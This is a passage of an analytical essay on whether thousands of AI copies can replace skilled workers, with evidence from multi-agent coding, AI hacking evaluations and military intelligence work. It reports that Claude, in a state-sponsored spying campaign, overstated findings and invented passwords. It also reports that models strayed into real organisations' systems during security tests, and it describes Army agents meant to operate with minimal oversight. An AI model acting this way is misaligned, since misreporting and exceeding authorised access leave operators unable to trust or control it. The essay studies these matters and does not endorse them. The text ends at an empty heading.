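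Cursor also removed an agent that had checked and merged all changes, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. It stopped requiring every change to be error-free, since one small mistake could halt the whole system while dozens of agents tried to fix it. The error rate stayed low and steady, and Lin suggests a final round of repairs before release. Tolerating errors until then is reasonable for a browser under development, but it would be harder to accept in software that controls a weapon.

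At its peak the system made about 1,000 code changes an hour. Lin reports that token output grew in proportion to the number of agents, but neither code changes nor tokens measure how good the browser was. Fortune (2026) called systems of this kind buggy, incomplete and expensive to run. The experiment shows that hundreds of copies can work on one program for a week without the work becoming chaotic, but it doesn't show how many human programmers they were equivalent to.

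### Merging in the second half of 2026

Later experiments have focused on clashes between agents. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) gave eight programming projects to teams of 1 to 32 agents. Tokens used per agent fell as teams grew to about eight members, then rose. They interpret this as the point where the burden of coordination begins to outweigh the benefit of sharing. Token use is weak evidence for that, because an agent with little to do may also use few tokens, and token counts don't show how fast or how well the teams worked.

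Advance planning seems to prevent the simplest clashes. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) ran scripted tests in which up to 32 agents rewrote one file at the same time. The number of conflicts was always one less than the number of agents. Warning the agents didn't help, because the warning came after the edit. Scheduling the edits beforehand removed every conflict, but the agents then had to edit the file one at a time.

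Keeping agents in separate files is not enough to prevent conflicts either. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) examined 715 pairs of changes that agents had proposed to software projects. In 47.3% of the pairs that conflicted, the two agents had edited no files in common. They conflicted because the agents had started from different versions of the project. Changes can also merge cleanly and still fail to work together. *Claim Plane* (2026) cites a benchmark in which two agents are each assigned a feature that either might build alone, and performance drops substantially when they have to build both features together.

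When the number of code merges a day at Anthropic grew more than tenfold, the company found that its system for storing and combining code had become the biggest bottleneck in its software development. Replacing the system took five months. The delay was temporary, but an organisation that suddenly acquires thousands of AI copies should expect several such delays, one after another.

### When a thousand copies equal a thousand workers

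Copies come closest to matching the same number of people when a job consists of many pieces that nobody needs to combine, such as translating ten thousand captured documents. Each piece must be small enough for one copy to take in at once. If the pieces have to fit together, somebody has to decide in advance how they will connect, and a machine must be able to test each piece separately. The Linux kernel had an excellent automatic check, but at first it covered only the whole, so sixteen agents could not use it to find where to look.

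People also struggle when these conditions are missing. A thousand programmers working on one bug would get in each other's way, so copies may do as well as people on such a task, though neither group would achieve much. Copies fall behind people mainly where the work depends on years of shared experience that no one has written down. An engineer who remembers why a design failed a decade ago can save a team months of work, while a new session has that information only if it is in the notes.

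How well a task divides depends partly on engineering. Carlini split one problem into many by using GCC for comparison. Cursor's agents got several times as much done after breaking the browser into self-contained parts, because they spent less time waiting for the whole program to compile. Copies that are good at planning could find such divisions themselves, and Cursor's planners already do some of this. But for the projects where dividing the work matters most, the owner may not know whether a good division exists until someone finds one.

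### Faster copies instead of more copies

Proponents have a good answer to Amdahl's law: copies can think faster than people. Working ten times as fast shortens both serial and parallel work. In the example with 5% serial work, a thousand copies at ten times human speed (the low end of Amodei's range) would finish 196 times as fast as one person.

At a current speed of 50 tokens a second, a copy would need between 33 minutes and 5.6 hours to get through the 100,000 to 1 million tokens that GPT-5 used for an hour of human software work. It might therefore be slower than the person it replaces, though it also works nights and weekends.

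An owner can make each copy faster by running fewer copies on the same chips, because the chips then have fewer caches to read before each token. On Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6, with 128,000 tokens of text per copy, one rack can run 1,200 copies at roughly 100 tokens a second each. With 120 copies, each runs at more than 500 tokens a second, 5.5 times as fast, but total output falls by about 45%. This estimate counts only the time spent reading memory, so the real trade-off will differ.

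A model that generates 500 tokens a second, and needs as many tokens as GPT-5 for the same work, would do an hour of human work in 3 to 33 minutes. If the 50 days of serial work in the example are ordinary eight-hour days, the model would finish them in one to nine days of running continuously. This substantially answers the objection, because no human team of any size could work through the steps that fast. But if expert work needed a hundred times as much reasoning as GPT-5 used, and that reasoning also had to be done in order, the same steps would take between three months and two and a half years.

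Faster thinking doesn't shorten the time a project spends waiting. If 10 of the 50 days go on running other programs, obtaining permission or carrying out physical tests, the project takes at least 10 days however fast the copies think. Cursor met this limit even though its project involved no physical work. Hundreds of agents were compiling the browser at once, and reading and writing files on disk took more time than thinking did. Better organisation and more machines can reduce that kind of delay, but the example shows how quickly something other than thinking becomes the limit.

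Having many copies can also save some time by letting them start a step before the previous one finishes. If a step has four possible results, four copies can begin the next step immediately, each assuming a different result, and the owner keeps the work that matches the actual result. Completing five such steps in the time of one takes 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 copies, and a sixth step takes another 1,024. A thousand copies used this way would speed up serial work only about fivefold, and only where someone can list the possible results in advance.

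## Hacking as the strongest test case

Hacking avoids most of the delays that hold back a large engineering project. If a thousand copies each search a different program for flaws, they have no work to merge and rarely wait for one another. They don't need a laboratory or factory. A machine can often check the result, such as whether an input crashed the target or an intruder reached the protected file. In the invented cost example, such a check let a system that fails 98 times in 100 compete with an expert on price.

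Skilled people are also hard to find. Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, counts more than forty states that have set up a military cyber command. In his book *No Shortcuts* (2022), he argues that many of them can do little with it, largely because they lack the right staff. If the copying argument fails in a field so well suited to it, it is unlikely to succeed in weapons design or military planning.

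An attacker needs at least two technical skills. One is finding a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its makers didn't intend. The other is building an exploit, the input or program that uses the flaw to gain access or control. AI systems became good at these skills at different times, which affects how sudden the change looks.

### From a staged contest to a real campaign

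DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge to see whether machines could find and repair software flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs, and seven teams' systems searched about 54 million lines of code. They found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. In the semi-final a year earlier, they had found 37%. Planted flaws may be easier to find than those that have survived years of expert attention, but the systems also found 18 real ones.

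A few months later, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reported a test in which ten professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in a live university network of about 8,000 computers. The researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, lets one model direct as many sub-agents as it needs and sorts the findings automatically. It came second overall with nine valid findings, and 82% of its submissions were valid. Other agents did worse than most of the professionals, so the system built around the model mattered as well as the model itself.

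Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The agents' main advantage was working through many machines at once. But they struggled with software with a graphical interface, and they raised more false alarms than the professionals did. Somebody has to investigate those false alarms, which adds to the cost of each accepted result.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude in a spying campaign, which the company had detected in September. It judged with high confidence that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made four to six important decisions in each operation. If Claude's share took no human time, each operator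 could have done five to ten times as much as before.

The results were much less impressive than the division of labour. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, for example reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as secret. The operators therefore had to check its claims, which Anthropic saw as an obstacle to fully automatic attacks. Outside researchers complained that the company had published too little technical evidence to confirm its account. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a paper by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues from the US Army's cyber institute at West Point, calls the September operation the first documented autonomous cyber attack. "Autonomous" seems too strong for a campaign in which people made the important decisions and had to check the findings.

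### Seven months ahead of the trend

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model separately, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

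AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks for practice attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from the first survey of the network to full control, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved a second range, modelled on an industrial site, in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

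These figures show how a modest improvement can look abrupt. Average progress rose by 38%, from 16 steps to 22, while complete takeovers went from none to three in ten. If every step must succeed and all are equally hard, the chance of finishing all 32 is the chance of completing one, raised to the 32nd power. A model that completes each step 90% of the time finishes 3% of its attempts. At 97% it finishes 38%, and at 99% it finishes 72%. In real attempts the model can retry a failed step, which improves its chance of finishing. But the change will still look much sharper when measured by finished attacks than by steps completed.

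Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) comes closest to a direct test of discontinuity. It combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into one index and fitted a straight line to the best scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. AI Impacts requires a lead of ten years for even a moderate discontinuity, about 17 times Mythos Preview's lead, so by that standard the model's skill at building exploits continued an already fast trend.

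AISI's own estimates show a similar trend. AISI measures the length of hacking task, in expert hours, that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both beat that trend. But AISI had only six of its longest tasks, and the two models solved nearly all of them. The test was therefore too easy to show how far above the trend they were, and AISI couldn't tell whether they had started a new one.

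### Finding flaws: a jump in spending

Epoch AI found it much harder to say whether Mythos Preview was a large practical advance in finding flaws. By its count, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. If reports had previously been growing 20% a year, the May figure would be about six years ahead of trend. If they had been growing 10% a year, it would be more than twelve years ahead, which would count as a moderate discontinuity. On either assumption, the number of flaws found jumped much further than the models' ability.

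The most likely reason is money. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their own software, and OpenAI had started a similar programme. Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid for such a thorough search. The security company AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview, though recognising a flaw in code someone has singled out is easier than finding it in a large program.

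The most informative case is curl, a data-transfer tool and one of the most heavily audited programs in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools did.

This pattern fits the claim that supply jumps when owners start to buy. Models had probably reached expert level at finding flaws some time before April 2026, without much visible effect. Then a well-publicised model and a large budget arrived together, and the number of reported flaws rose within weeks. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had done a year's worth of its testing in under three weeks.

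Better exploits probably contributed as well. Partners such as Cloudflare said that Mythos Preview raised few false alarms, partly because it could build a working exploit to confirm that a suspected flaw was real. This works as an automatic check and saves expert time, which limits output when people do the checking. The model was also better at judging which flaws were serious. So progress in building exploits reduced the cost of accepted results in finding flaws, and a chart of flaw-finding ability alone would not show this.

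Zvi wrote in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos was not a break in the trend, given its greater size and the time that had passed, but that AI's hacking ability had crossed a threshold and become "quite scary". Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos* also described a dangerous "threshold effect". Both judgments are consistent with Epoch AI's figures, since a model can stay close to a trend line and still become capable enough to let its owner do something new.

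Anthropic's lead was short, though its exact length depends on which version of Mythos is compared. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. Epoch AI later explained that some of these comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that the version Anthropic's partners received was much better at building exploits. In AISI's tests, models whose weights anyone can download were four to five months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months in early 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI cautioned that this didn't show whether open models would reproduce the more recent jumps as quickly.

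### The results since September

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 4 September 2026 and rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework, as Goryachev reported. AISI then tested the model on Zero Energy, the hardest range it had built. Unlike The Last Ones, a weakly defended network with a planned route for the attacker, Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, both models took over the network in every completed run, while their predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with the twelfth stopped by an unrelated technical fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

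Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. At that price, the agency in the earlier example could buy 20,000 attempts a day with its $1 million. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded the same day with the post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

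The test still differed from a real attack. No security team was watching the network, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were switched off. The missing safeguards matter less for military use, because a state that owned the weights could also switch them off. With twelve successes in twelve runs, the true success rate could still be as low as 78%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

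The security company Irregular compared the same two generations on a wider set of tests. Its FrontierCyber suite tests whether models can find and use unknown flaws in real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench tests whether they can carry out an attack from beginning to end. The table shows AISI's result alongside the figures from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
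|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy (completed runs) | 0% | 100% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |

The same change of model moved results from no success to complete success on one test, doubled them on another, and left them unchanged on the hardest problems. GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for models. Which result matters to a state depends on its target. An adversary's ordinary office networks may resemble Zero Energy, while its best-protected military systems may be more like the elite challenges.

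Several developers have published comparable scores on CyScenarioBench, so it also provides a longer series, which has no obvious break. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%, Mythos Preview scored 29.2% and its successor, Mythos 5, scored 36.7%, before GPT-6 Astra reached 59%.

More computing also improves a single attack. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that each tenfold increase in tokens produced roughly the same amount of extra progress, with no sign of levelling off. An owner with a large stock of chips can therefore either attack many ordinary targets or try much harder against one difficult target, although the computing needed for further progress on a single target grows quickly.

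### What the US Army is building

The US Army has begun to assign AI agents to the jobs of a whole unit. Army Cyber Command, which runs the Army's defensive and offensive network operations, set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people, in April 2026, according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*. The task force started with agents for a few roles, such as data engineer. By October it had "mapped out" agents for an entire Cyber Protection Team, which defends military networks, according to Lawrence (2026) in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*.

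The agents practise in an isolated environment. People review their work, retrain them, and then gradually let them work on the Army's real network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said that no agent had strayed yet and that the Army would loosen its restrictions in steps. In August he had said that people still took responsibility for every risk, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. An operator must also check an agent's work before the two move on to the next task. While that rule lasts, the number of operators limits how many agents the Army can use, so copying the agents adds little.

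A second programme began with a scenario very close to the copying argument. Army officials brought 14 companies to the Pentagon and asked how they would respond if an adversary launched thousands of autonomous attacks at once, according to AFCEA. The exercise led to Project Griffin, a system of agents that would read data from the Army's network sensors and act against intruders. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies or teams applied and that the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Army wants the agents to work quickly without running up large token bills, and that it worries an adversary could attack the agents and use them as a way in.

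ECHOTRIBBLE is the offensive counterpart. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Army sent possible contractors documents describing agents that would move through an adversary's networks and "neutralize" targets there. According to public documents, the tool must work with minimal human oversight. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems such a mandate was "incredibly dangerous".

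The programme is at an early stage. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, found from public records that companies submitted 65 proposals, five presented theirs in October, and the Army picked one on 8 October. In slides from June, the prototype was due about 23 November, roughly six months after work began. But the Army still hadn't signed a contract in October, so a prototype that takes six months would arrive in spring 2027 at the earliest.

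Eubank thinks technology is the smaller part of the problem. According to Breaking Defense, he told reporters that he had listed 19 things the command needed to work on, and none of them was a product. His examples were the workforce, the organisation's structure, and a decision about how much risk to accept from agents. Danzig described the same obstacle when he said that AI's military effect depends on how well the armed forces absorb it.

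### What an attack needs besides hackers

Scholars of cyber conflict doubted its military value long before AI agents could hack. In a 2017 article in *International Security*, Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University argued that the balance between attack and defence exists only between two particular adversaries, not in cyberspace as a whole. It depends on what each side expects to gain, minus what it must spend, and the spending depends mostly on how skilfully each organisation manages complicated technology. She thought attackers had done well because many defenders ran their systems badly and because attackers often wanted something simple, such as a copy of a file.

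Causing precise physical damage is much harder. Slayton examined Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, and concluded that it very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. *Attack vs. Defense in Nation-State Cyber Operations* (Schneier, 2017) draws a general lesson from Slayton's article, that an attack takes more than finding and exploiting a vulnerability and that the additional work helps offset the attacker's advantage.

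Copies reduce what attackers spend on skilled computer work. But Slayton also estimated that both sides in the Stuxnet case valued the outcome at about a hundred times what they spent, so lower costs would hardly have changed the decision to attack. Cheap labour should matter more for the many smaller operations that states would like to carry out but can't staff. It also makes it less expensive for defenders to manage their networks well, and Slayton saw poor network management as their main failing.

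Smeets says a cyber force needs people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. He puts people first, including many who aren't hackers, such as analysts, linguists, lawyers and system administrators. AI copies can supply exploits and tools and take over much of the technical staff's work. They can't give a unit legal authority to attack or settle a dispute over whether to disable a network or keep spying on it. A state whose new cyber command has money and legal authority but no talent would gain the most, while one like the United States, which already has skilled hackers, would run into the organisational limits sooner.

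Smeets has also argued that cyber weapons are transitory, because they stop working when defenders fix the flaw or notice the intrusion. Suppose a state that wants to be ready for war needs access to ten enemy networks on a day it can't predict, and each month it loses access to 5% of the networks it has entered. After a year it still has access to 54%, so it must enter 19 to keep ten. AI copies can do that work and replace each loss as it occurs. But if defenders start using AI too and the monthly loss rises to 20%, only 7% remain after a year, and the state must enter almost 150.

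Lennart Maschmeyer, also then at ETH Zurich, offered the most specific theory in a 2021 article, *The Subversive Trilemma*. He argued that an attacker who wants more speed, intensity or control usually has to give up some of the other two. A fast operation leaves less time to study the target, so its effects are weaker or harder to predict. A more damaging one takes longer to prepare, and the defender is more likely to discover it. He studied five major operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017 and concluded that this trade-off had limited the strategic value of all five.

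Two attacks on Ukraine show both ends of the trade-off. In December 2015, hackers who had spent at least six months in the networks of Ukrainian power companies cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers. The companies restored it within about six hours. In June 2017, the NotPetya attack did far more damage, but it spread to companies around the world, including some in Russia. The White House later put the total damage at about $10 billion.

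Copies relax the limit on speed because much of the preparation is reading, mapping and testing. Suppose an attack takes 180 days to prepare, of which 162 are skilled work and 18 are spent waiting for things the attacker can't hurry. Copies that work ten times as fast as people would cut the total to about 34 days. The attacker could instead use the full 180 days to prepare a more damaging attack. The gain is smaller when the attacker has to test on physical equipment, as with centrifuges or power stations, because waiting takes up more of the schedule.

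Running more copies is likely to worsen the problem of control, because there are more chances for error. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real organisations' systems during security tests, as Martin (2026) recounted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. If each operation has a 0.1% chance of straying into the wrong system, a thousand independent operations have a 63% chance of at least one such accident. An owner can reduce the risk by having people approve each important step, but this slows the work. Armed forces that want agents to work with minimal oversight are accepting less control in return for more operations.

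Even a well-controlled attack helps only if other forces can take advantage of the disruption. On the morning Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some that the Ukrainian armed forces used. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. It was well timed, but Ukraine found other ways to communicate, and the Russian army, which had supply problems that more hackers could not have fixed, failed to take Kyiv.

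Proponents can fairly reply that all these cases involved only a few operations at a time. Human teams have to choose a handful of targets, but a state with thousands of capable copies might prepare hundreds of attacks for the same morning, on communications, railways, fuel depots and power stations. Defenders who recover from one failure by relying on another system might have nothing to fall back on. No war has tested an attack on this scale, and Maschmeyer's evidence can't rule it out. Every operation would still have to stay hidden until the chosen day, and copies that use the same tools could all lose their access if a defender discovers one of them.

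### Repairing software before attackers reach it

Defenders were the first to use AI hackers on a large scale. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this a "differential access" programme, meaning one that gives defenders a capability before others. The project's partners, which include large technology companies, used the model to search their own products for vulnerabilities.

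Mozilla reported that a single release of its Firefox browser in April 2026 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla rated the new model as highly as elite security researchers but saw no entirely new kinds of flaw. This is encouraging for defenders, because if the flaws are of familiar kinds and limited in number, copies of a model can keep searching until they find few more, as seems to have happened with curl.

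Defenders can also search systems that outsiders can't easily see. AISI spent two weeks using various models to look for faults in a test version of its own research platform. It found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The work has since spread well beyond Glasswing. The developers of the Linux kernel, the operating-system core used as a test in the compiler project, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

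A patch protects users only after they install it, and many military and industrial systems can't simply restart for an update. David Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He cites a maxim of the security researcher Halvar Flake that attackers' problems are technical, while defenders' problems are political. An attacker whose agent makes a mistake can usually try another target, but a hospital whose defensive agent shuts down the wrong server may harm its patients, so it has good reason to keep a person in charge.

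Attacks rose later than repairs did. In September and again in early November 2026, British officials said that experts hadn't yet seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers relied largely on ready-made hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. They exploited only known weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked.

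So far, AI seems to have given attackers more labour but not greater skill. This supports the copying argument's claim about numbers, because cheap agents can try old weaknesses on many more targets than people could. It also means familiar precautions still work. The NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but thinks it unlikely to change their goals, according to *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review.

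Defenders may eventually be able to rule out some kinds of attack through formal verification. This means writing a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers, then having a small, trusted program check each step. A correct proof shows that a specific kind of flaw is absent, whereas testing can only show that nobody has found one yet. Formal verification has traditionally taken too much work for most software. Proving the core of one secure operating system, seL4, took about 20 person-years.

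Copies are extremely well suited to writing such proofs, because the checker will reject a false proof even if every copy makes the same mistake. Once a proof rules out a kind of flaw in a program, an attacker gains nothing by sending more copies to look for it.

Each proof covers only the properties someone chose to specify. For instance, a program proven never to crash with a memory error would still let in an intruder who has a valid password. In most of the summer's accidental break-ins, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

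## Intelligence analysis and military planning

AI copies that do intelligence analysis or military planning have few of the automatic checks that make AI hacking cheap. A hacking agent usually learns at once whether it has broken in, but an analyst who warns of an invasion may wait months to find out if the warning was right, and a planner may never learn whether a rejected plan would have worked better. Armed forces still have plenty of work for extra analysts, because they collect far more material than their people can read.

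### From collection to report

In *AI and Expertise*, an article on the CIA's website, the pseudonymous counterintelligence analyst Martin describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Leaders can't sit in on another government's meetings or inspect its missiles, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe for them and interpret what it finds.

A government that sees tanks gathering near its border wants to know whether its neighbour is planning an exercise or an invasion. Its intelligence service first collects evidence. Satellites photograph the tanks, listening stations record radio traffic, and case officers question their sources in the neighbour's capital. Analysts then translate the material, remove duplicates and pick out the small part that bears on the question. They interpret what remains, perhaps by comparing the fuel and medical supplies near the tanks with those at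 last year's exercise. They then judge how likely an invasion is and report, often in a page or two, to someone who must decide whether to call up the reserves.

Copies of an AI model increase output most in sorting intelligence material, because each copy can work through its own batch and the results don't have to be fitted together. Copies can also do much of the interpretation, though one may need what another has found. They add much less to judgment, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging the judgments of a thousand may be little better than averaging those of five. Copies also can't photograph tanks or recruit sources, and the person who reads the report has no more time than before.

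### More images than analysts

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says that drones in Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the video. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts working every day of the year. No intelligence service could recruit that many people to review one company's images, but a large data centre could run that many copies of an expert-level AI. CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), from a research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, similarly warns that intelligence agencies risk "drowning in data" if they don't use AI.

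The US military's main software for this work is the Maven Smart System, which puts data from many sensors on one map, marks possible targets for people to review, and passes strike requests up the chain of command. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a CSET study (Probasco 2024), reported that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people. The earlier cell had more than 2,000 and is widely considered the most efficient in US military history.

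If productivity in this work had otherwise grown by 4% a year, Maven's hundredfold saving in staff would have taken 117 years instead of 21. That would make Maven a discontinuity of about 96 years, near the top of AI Impacts' moderate range. But the comparison is loose, because the 20 soldiers were taking part in exercises, with practice targets and no real enemy. Probasco also relied largely on interviews and gave no figures for the performance of either cell. The improvement also took years of work by at least 21 companies, which revised the software in 90-day cycles alongside the soldiers who used it.

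Much of the saving probably came from connecting databases. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that people used to spend 97% of their time getting the data together and 3% analysing it. Taken literally, those figures mean that instant analysis would have raised their output by about 3%, while instant data gathering would have raised it about 33-fold. Maven therefore shows that a state's supply of analysis can jump without expert-level AI.

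### Language models in war and at the CIA

Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. Language models are a newer addition. According to press reports cited by CSIS, the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude through Maven in that war. It also used Claude through another system from Palantir, Maven's main contractor, in the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro.

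An anonymous official at the US agency for satellite intelligence said language models had made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. If the two gains multiply, the total is fiftyfold. These are estimates from people close to the programme, and the number of targets struck also depends on aircraft, missiles and target lists drawn up before the war. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the agency, said language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions, suggest courses of action and find patterns in thousands of detections. People still check the labels that Maven's AI produces.

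In April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). The agency expects to build AI "co-workers" into all its analytic platforms within two years (Semafor, *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans*, 2026). Ellis said they would help draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's standards, but wouldn't do the analysts' thinking. He expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, but it is planning for gradual change.

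A dispute over Claude also showed that a government may not control the copies it relies on. Anthropic refused to drop terms that restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said he couldn't easily start using other models, because connecting one to classified systems takes a lot of work. Someone has to do that work before an operator can start a thousand copies in minutes.

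### Prediction and judgment

Some doubts about AI analysts would remain even if each copy were as good as a human expert. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction here means filling in missing information, such as next week's weather or the type of vehicle in a blurred photograph. Judgment means deciding how to value outcomes, including which targets are off limits and how many losses an objective justifies.

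When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter to go with it. By the same logic, Goldfarb and Lindsay expect cheap prediction to make data and human judgment more valuable. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021), in *Prediction and Judgment*, add that war may not supply either as well as commerce does. Their earlier paper sorts military tasks by how much data there is and how hard the judgment is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
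|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines do better (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (mistaken targets) |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

Goldfarb and Lindsay define judgment narrowly, so their definition is more compatible with the copying argument than their conclusion suggests. They would class an analyst's answer to whether a neighbouring country will invade as a prediction, although analysts would call it a judgment. Copies of expert-level AI could therefore do most of an analyst's work, while a minister would still judge what risk to accept.

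The number of people a force needs then depends on how many predictions one judgment can cover. A commander who can state in advance which vehicles to strike, and under what conditions, can settle a thousand cases with one decision. But if each case raises a new political or moral question, someone has to decide each one separately.

Goldfarb and Lindsay also argue that past automation mostly moved military labour from one task to another. For example, guided weapons let smaller forces hit more targets, but directing those forces required larger headquarters. Maven's record is mixed. One targeting cell needed a hundredth of the staff, but the system had more than 20,000 users by May 2025 and perhaps 80,000 a year later, if the growth Palantir reports continued.

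Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, examined how analysts combine several kinds of intelligence to find and track targets. They concluded that the Air Force must carefully prepare and label its data before AI can make much use of it. They also advised it to choose only a few new tools, because analysts are tired of learning them, and to plan for analysts losing the skills that AI takes over. Losing those skills could raise the cost of an accepted result, because experts learned to check AI's work by doing the same work themselves.

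### Missing information

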